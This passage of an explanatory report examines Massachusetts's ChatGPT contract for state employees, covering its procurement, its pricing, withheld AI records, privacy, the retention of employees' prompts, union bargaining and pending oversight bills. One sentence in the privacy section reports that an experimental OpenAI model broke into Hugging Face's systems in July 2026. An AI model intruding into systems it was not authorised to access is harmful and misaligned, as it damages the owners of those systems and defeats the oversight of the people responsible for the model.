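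The last part of the administration's case is responsibility. Snyder said that under the "human at the helm" rule, a person always reviews AI output before it reaches the public. This is plausible for a letter that an employee drafts with ChatGPT, but it cannot be true of the RMV assistant, which answers the public in real time with no employee reading its answers first. The assistant is the state's most heavily used public AI tool and the one with the best evidence of demand. The risk from its unreviewed answers is modest, since it works from public information and people can check what it tells them on the RMV's website.

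## The disputes over procurement, privacy, labor and oversight

Most critics of the ChatGPT contract object less to state employees using AI than to how Healey's administration chose and introduced the tool. Erika Uyterhoeven, a Democratic state representative from Somerville, made the fullest case in *Healey's OpenAI state contract and why it matters to you*, a newsletter she published the week after the announcement. She argued that Healey had committed 40,000 employees to one company for three years on the advice of a task force full of executives with financial ties to that company. She also said the state held no open competition and did not consult the workers who would use the tool or the residents whose data it would handle.

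Uyterhoeven also objected to OpenAI itself, because federal immigration enforcement uses its technology and the company had dropped its ban on military uses. She complained that outsiders couldn't check the protections because the administration had not released the contract, but she did not accuse the state of sharing data with immigration authorities.

Jonathan Cohn, policy director of the advocacy group Progressive Massachusetts, told The Shoestring that Healey had not asked state employees whether the tool would help them and that "no one was clamoring to do this". The National Association of Government Employees (NAGE), a union representing about 15,000 state employees, said the administration was rushing and should have bargained first.

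### The task force's supposed recommendation

On the published record, the task force did not recommend the deal. Its report endorses no vendor, and Healey's order creating it had expired eight months before EOTSS asked for bids. *Tell Gov. Healey*, an Action Network campaign letter, nevertheless repeats the claim that Healey acted on the task force's recommendation. The confusion may have begun because the task force did urge state government to keep adopting AI.

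Uyterhoeven named five members whose employers had links to OpenAI, but the links vary widely in strength. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and Fidelity Investments put money into OpenAI's latest funding round, so both could gain from its success. Amazon signed a $38 billion deal with OpenAI in November 2025, long after the task force had finished. The other two members worked for companies that use OpenAI's technology, which gives those companies little reason to want the state to buy it too. Google, whose Gemini competes with ChatGPT, also had a seat.

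Uyterhoeven asked for conflict-of-interest disclosures from these members. Disclosures from the officials who scored the bids matter more. Snyder, who co-chaired the task force and ran the office that made the purchase, is the clearest link between the two. Uyterhoeven does not allege in the newsletter that he has any financial tie to OpenAI.

Uyterhoeven also wrote that the state had 22 people advising the governor on AI, without "a single worker who will use it". The final membership was 26, and organized labor had one seat, held by Chrissy Lynch of the state AFL-CIO. Uyterhoeven's criticism is stronger if it is limited to state workers, because Lynch leads a federation of many unions and did not hold her seat on behalf of executive branch employees in particular.

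### A competition among existing state vendors

Uyterhoeven is right that the state issued a request for quotes instead of an open call for proposals. She also said that the state made the request under a contract held by Carahsoft, the reseller that won, and that OpenAI sells to governments only through Carahsoft. By her account, the competition was designed for OpenAI to win.

Under the bidding documents, a vendor could have offered a rival to ChatGPT. The text of the request on BidNet Direct describes a chat assistant that can draft, summarize, analyze and translate, and it names no product. HigherGov's *RFQ 26-04261 for AI Assistant and Implementation Partner* shows that any current vendor on either of two statewide contracts, ITS60 for cloud services and ITS75 for software, could bid. ITS75 had seven resellers, according to a contract summary by the Operational Services Division (2024).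 An AI company without a place on either contract would have needed a reseller to bid for it.

Carahsoft's exclusivity also looks doubtful. In October 2025, at least four other firms bid to sell ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the product, to the County of Kauai in Hawaii, according to the county's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise Annual Subscription* (2025). Carahsoft could still be the main wholesaler, since those firms may have planned to get their licenses through it, but it was not the only company that could offer ChatGPT to a government buyer.

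EOTSS posted the request on 22 September 2025 and gave vendors 25 days to respond. It expected to announce a result on 31 October, as BINJ reported, but did not name Carahsoft the apparent winner until 27 January. According to *Massachusetts Launching ChatGPT Assistant Across Executive Branch* (Young, 2026), Healey apparently revealed the plan on the evening of 12 February, at a technology industry party that was not on her public schedule, and formally announced it the next morning.

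An EOTSS spokesperson told The Shoestring that the process was "rigorous" and "transparent". The state does not appear to have published the list of bidders or their scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT beat a serious rival. If three resellers had all offered ChatGPT, for example, they would have competed on price without giving the state a choice of AI model. For name-brand software bought through ITS75, agencies must seek at least three quotes and record their reasons if they reject the lowest. If those rules applied here, some of the documents Uyterhoeven wants should already be in the purchasing file.

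The description "transparent" is harder to defend. Officials did not respond when Young asked for the contract on the day of the announcement. More of the contract was known by April 2026, when Blank described its terms in some detail and called the request for quotes a standard process.

Blank, who praised Healey for the rollout, shares Uyterhoeven's worry and warned that the state risks depending too much on a single technology company. Uyterhoeven pointed to the federal Department of Health and Human Services, which gives its workers both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Switching suppliers would be fairly easy while employees mainly use the assistant to draft emails, but that will get harder as agencies connect their own data and build custom agents.

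She also wrote that Claude had passed the highest level of federal security review on its own, while ChatGPT relied on Microsoft's certification. The request asked vendors to show "alignment with recognized security and privacy certifications" but did not require that level, so this difference would not have disqualified ChatGPT. Evaluators could still have preferred another product because of it, and the missing scores would show whether they considered it.

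### What the assistant costs

The published prices are not obviously consistent. Uyterhoeven cited prices of $13 per employee per month and roughly $4.3 million a year. CommonWealth Beacon also reported $4.3 million a year, for three years. According to Young, the final offer was between $1.56 million and $3.36 million, depending on how many employees used the tool. The table shows which combinations of user numbers and prices would produce these figures.

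| Users | Price per user per month | Cost per year | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $13 | $1.56 million | Low end of the final offer |
| 40,000 | $7 | $3.36 million | High end of the final offer |
| 30,000 | $12 | $4.32 million | Reported contract cost |
| 40,000 | $9 | $4.32 million | Reported contract cost |
| 40,000 | $13 | $6.24 million | None |

If the reported total is right, the $13 price can't apply to all 40,000 employees. The figures suggest but don't prove a volume discount, with a price of $13 for the first 10,000 users and a lower price for a larger group. The difference between $3.36 million and $4.3 million might then be the cost of the two consulting firms. The state could settle the matter by publishing the price schedule.

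On any of these readings, Massachusetts got a low price. The Hawaii bids came to between $388 and $397 per user per year, or about $32 a month, for 150 users. They included a fixed allowance for more advanced models, which Massachusetts may have to buy separately, according to Blank. The price could also be higher at renewal. BINJ reported that OpenAI was offering ChatGPT Enterprise to some federal agencies for $1 for a year, so the company seems willing to give up revenue to win government customers. EOTSS did ask bidders to explain their long-term costs. It planned for an initial term of two years in its request, and it is unclear why the reported term is three.

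### Withheld records and blank privacy fields

The most substantial evidence about privacy relates to the state's other AI tools. After months of negotiation with a reporter for The Shoestring, EOTSS withheld all details of 31 of the 40 uses in its internal survey. It also withheld cost and usage reports and the technical logs that could have confirmed its claims that it handles data carefully.

None of the nine disclosed uses had a recorded privacy impact assessment, although some handle Social Security numbers or Medicaid data. Agencies had left the spreadsheet's fields for these assessments blank, and EOTSS did not directly answer a question about this. A blank field doesn't prove that nobody assessed the tool, and some of the tools, such as the one that answers engineers' questions from manuals, hardly need an assessment. But for a tool that summarizes calls about food benefits, the lack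 of a record is a serious lapse, even though the GenAI policy does not require one.

The reporter appealed, and in February 2026 Manza Arthur, the state's supervisor of public records, ordered EOTSS to give her office the withheld records for a private review. EOTSS had ten business days to comply, and Arthur then had up to fifteen to decide whether the refusal was legal, so a ruling was due by early April. The Shoestring published its findings before then.

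The Department of Transitional Assistance withholds some information to protect a vendor. It would not release the prompt its call tool uses to write summaries, citing "the proprietary nature of the prompt development". The prompt determines what the tool includes in a resident's benefits record, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool is instructed to record, say, a caller's immigration status.

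This matters more because the federal government has demanded personal data on every SNAP recipient, including immigration status. Massachusetts belongs to a coalition of 21 states fighting the demands, and a federal judge has blocked them twice, most recently in February 2026. An executive order behind the demands covers data "generated by" federally funded state programs, which might include AI summaries. Caseworkers' own notes would raise the same problem, so the tool adds to the risk only if its summaries record more than a caseworker would.

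The administration's best-known privacy promise, that vendors may not train AI on state data, covers the ChatGPT contract but not every AI project. In February 2026 the state's health office published a draft contract for a vendor to identify other insurers that should pay MassHealth members' bills. It allows the vendor to refine AI models on MassHealth data and requires it to return or destroy the data when the contract ends. The contract was only a draft, and training a model for one narrow task can be reasonable, but a resident who heard the ChatGPT promise could easily assume it applied here too.

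For the assistant itself, Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that OpenAI must keep the state's data in Massachusetts and that a leak would be "a public embarrassment" for the company. The contractual duty is the stronger of the two assurances, because the risk of embarrassment was evidently not enough to prevent a serious security failure in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fifteen states demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

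That incident involved an experimental model, not the state's closed workspace, so it is not evidence that anyone accessed Massachusetts data. Smith reported that in October advocates still had concerns about the assistant.

### Employees' prompts as public records

By the summer of 2026, Massachusetts had not settled how long agencies must keep employees' AI prompts. The records manager of the Boston area's transit authority raised the question in an email to the Records Conservation Board, which oversees how long agencies keep records. The board's *Minutes* (2026) for 1 July show that members wanted an overview of AI use in state government first and postponed the matter to August. It was on the agenda again for 5 August.

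Other governments have given different answers on whether AI interactions are public records. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) advises that a prompt and its output are public records whenever they relate to public business. Federal guidance is looser, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Using AI does not by itself create a federal record, and whether the material counts as one depends on how an agency creates, keeps and uses it.

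Massachusetts will probably end up closer to Washington. Its law defines public records broadly, as material in any form that public employees make or receive in their work, with exemptions for some material, such as private personal data. A prompt asking ChatGPT to summarize bids for a road contract easily fits that definition. Employees therefore take a risk if they rely on Snyder's assurance that they "get to keep" their prompts and "retain that personally." Managers may be unable to open the prompts, but the state could still have to release them in response to a records request or a lawsuit.

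The state's purchase allowed either approach. EOTSS asked bidders for activity logs that it could export for audits and for adjustable retention settings, "including the option for zero retention". Deleting prompts immediately would protect residents' data from a later breach but would also destroy the evidence of how an employee reached a mistaken conclusion. At its July meeting, the board discussed whether automated deletion of public records is appropriate and noted that retention guidelines also apply to outside vendors.

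### Two unions and two kinds of tool

NAGE's dispute with the administration is about timing. Theresa McGoldrick, a national officer of the union, told Young that officials had given it a "very high-level, nonspecific overview" that week. NAGE agreed to a voluntary pilot among EOTSS employees before any wider rollout. Then an email announced the tool to the whole executive branch, which McGoldrick called "very different than what we thought we were agreeing to". The union demanded to bargain. It does not oppose AI outright, but members feared losing significant duties or being required to use a tool the state calls voluntary.

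The administration can reply that it started with a small pilot at EOTSS and that nobody has to use the assistant. Whether it had to bargain first depends on whether the assistant changes working conditions, which under state law include standards of productivity and performance. An optional drafting tool might not change them. However, EOTSS plans to measure employees' use and set a target for raising it. Managers could then pressure employees to use the assistant, so NAGE has good reason to want a signed agreement that says use is voluntary.

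SEIU Local 509, which represents around 9,000 state employees, reached an agreement on the food-benefit call tool. A spokesperson told The Shoestring that members are satisfied with it because it protects jobs and keeps use voluntary. That tool was easier to bargain over than ChatGPT because it does one task for a known group of workers. Still, the agreement shows that the administration can reach terms with a union on AI, and its two main protections would also suit ChatGPT.

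Pennsylvania moved more slowly, running a year-long pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise with 175 employees in 14 agencies, who are believed to have saved 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, according to BINJ. That is about a fifth of a working day and probably too high for a typical employee, but even a tenth of that saving would cover the cost of a Massachusetts license within a month. The choice of participants is a more useful lesson, because Massachusetts began with staff of its technology office, whose experience is a poor guide to how a benefits caseworker will get on with the tool.

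### Bills that would tighten oversight

Two bills would put more legal limits on state agencies' use of AI. The FAIR Act, which the AFL-CIO's Lynch has strongly backed, would mainly restrict how employers use AI to monitor workers and decide on hiring, pay and job status. One clause would bar state agencies from buying or using an "automated decision system" unless that use is "specifically authorized in law". In spring 2026 the bill was before the House Ways and Means Committee, CommonWealth Beacon reported. A separate Senate bill would require agencies to audit AI tools for discriminatory effects and let individuals take legal action if the audits fall short.

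Probably neither bill had passed by October, when Smith said lawmakers were still weighing privacy and AI legislation. The FAIR Act's clause would be a drastic change because EOTSS can now approve such systems without asking the legislature. Depending on how courts read the definition, the clause could stop the tool that predicts which MassHealth members will become expensive to cover, and perhaps a harmless program that matches mentors with new transportation employees. The clause is less likely to stop ChatGPT as long as agencies don't use it in decisions. The audit bill would better address the gap in the GenAI policy, which gives residents no remedy for unfair treatment by a tool.

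A data privacy bill has moved further. The Senate passed a version in fall 2025 and the House had approved its own by June 2026, and the two chambers still had to reconcile them, according to GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026). The bill would limit the data companies may collect, so it would probably have little effect on state agencies' own use of AI.

In August 2026, lawmakers were also seeking the country's strictest state safeguards for AI, which OpenAI warned would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Massachusetts may therefore soon regulate a company it buys from. Alex Mark, a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, told BINJ that governments find it easier to regulate technology they use. But if agencies come to depend on ChatGPT, officials could hesitate to impose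 rules that might disrupt it.

Publishing a list of state agencies' AI uses would be an improvement that needs no new law. Federal agencies must publish theirs every year, and many states do the same, but Massachusetts does not, as Blank pointed out. Virginia has reported 120 current or planned uses by its agencies. Such lists usually give a short description of each use, its launch date, the vendor and the safeguards that apply. EOTSS could quickly publish a basic version from its existing internal survey, withholding only the details that would help an attacker.
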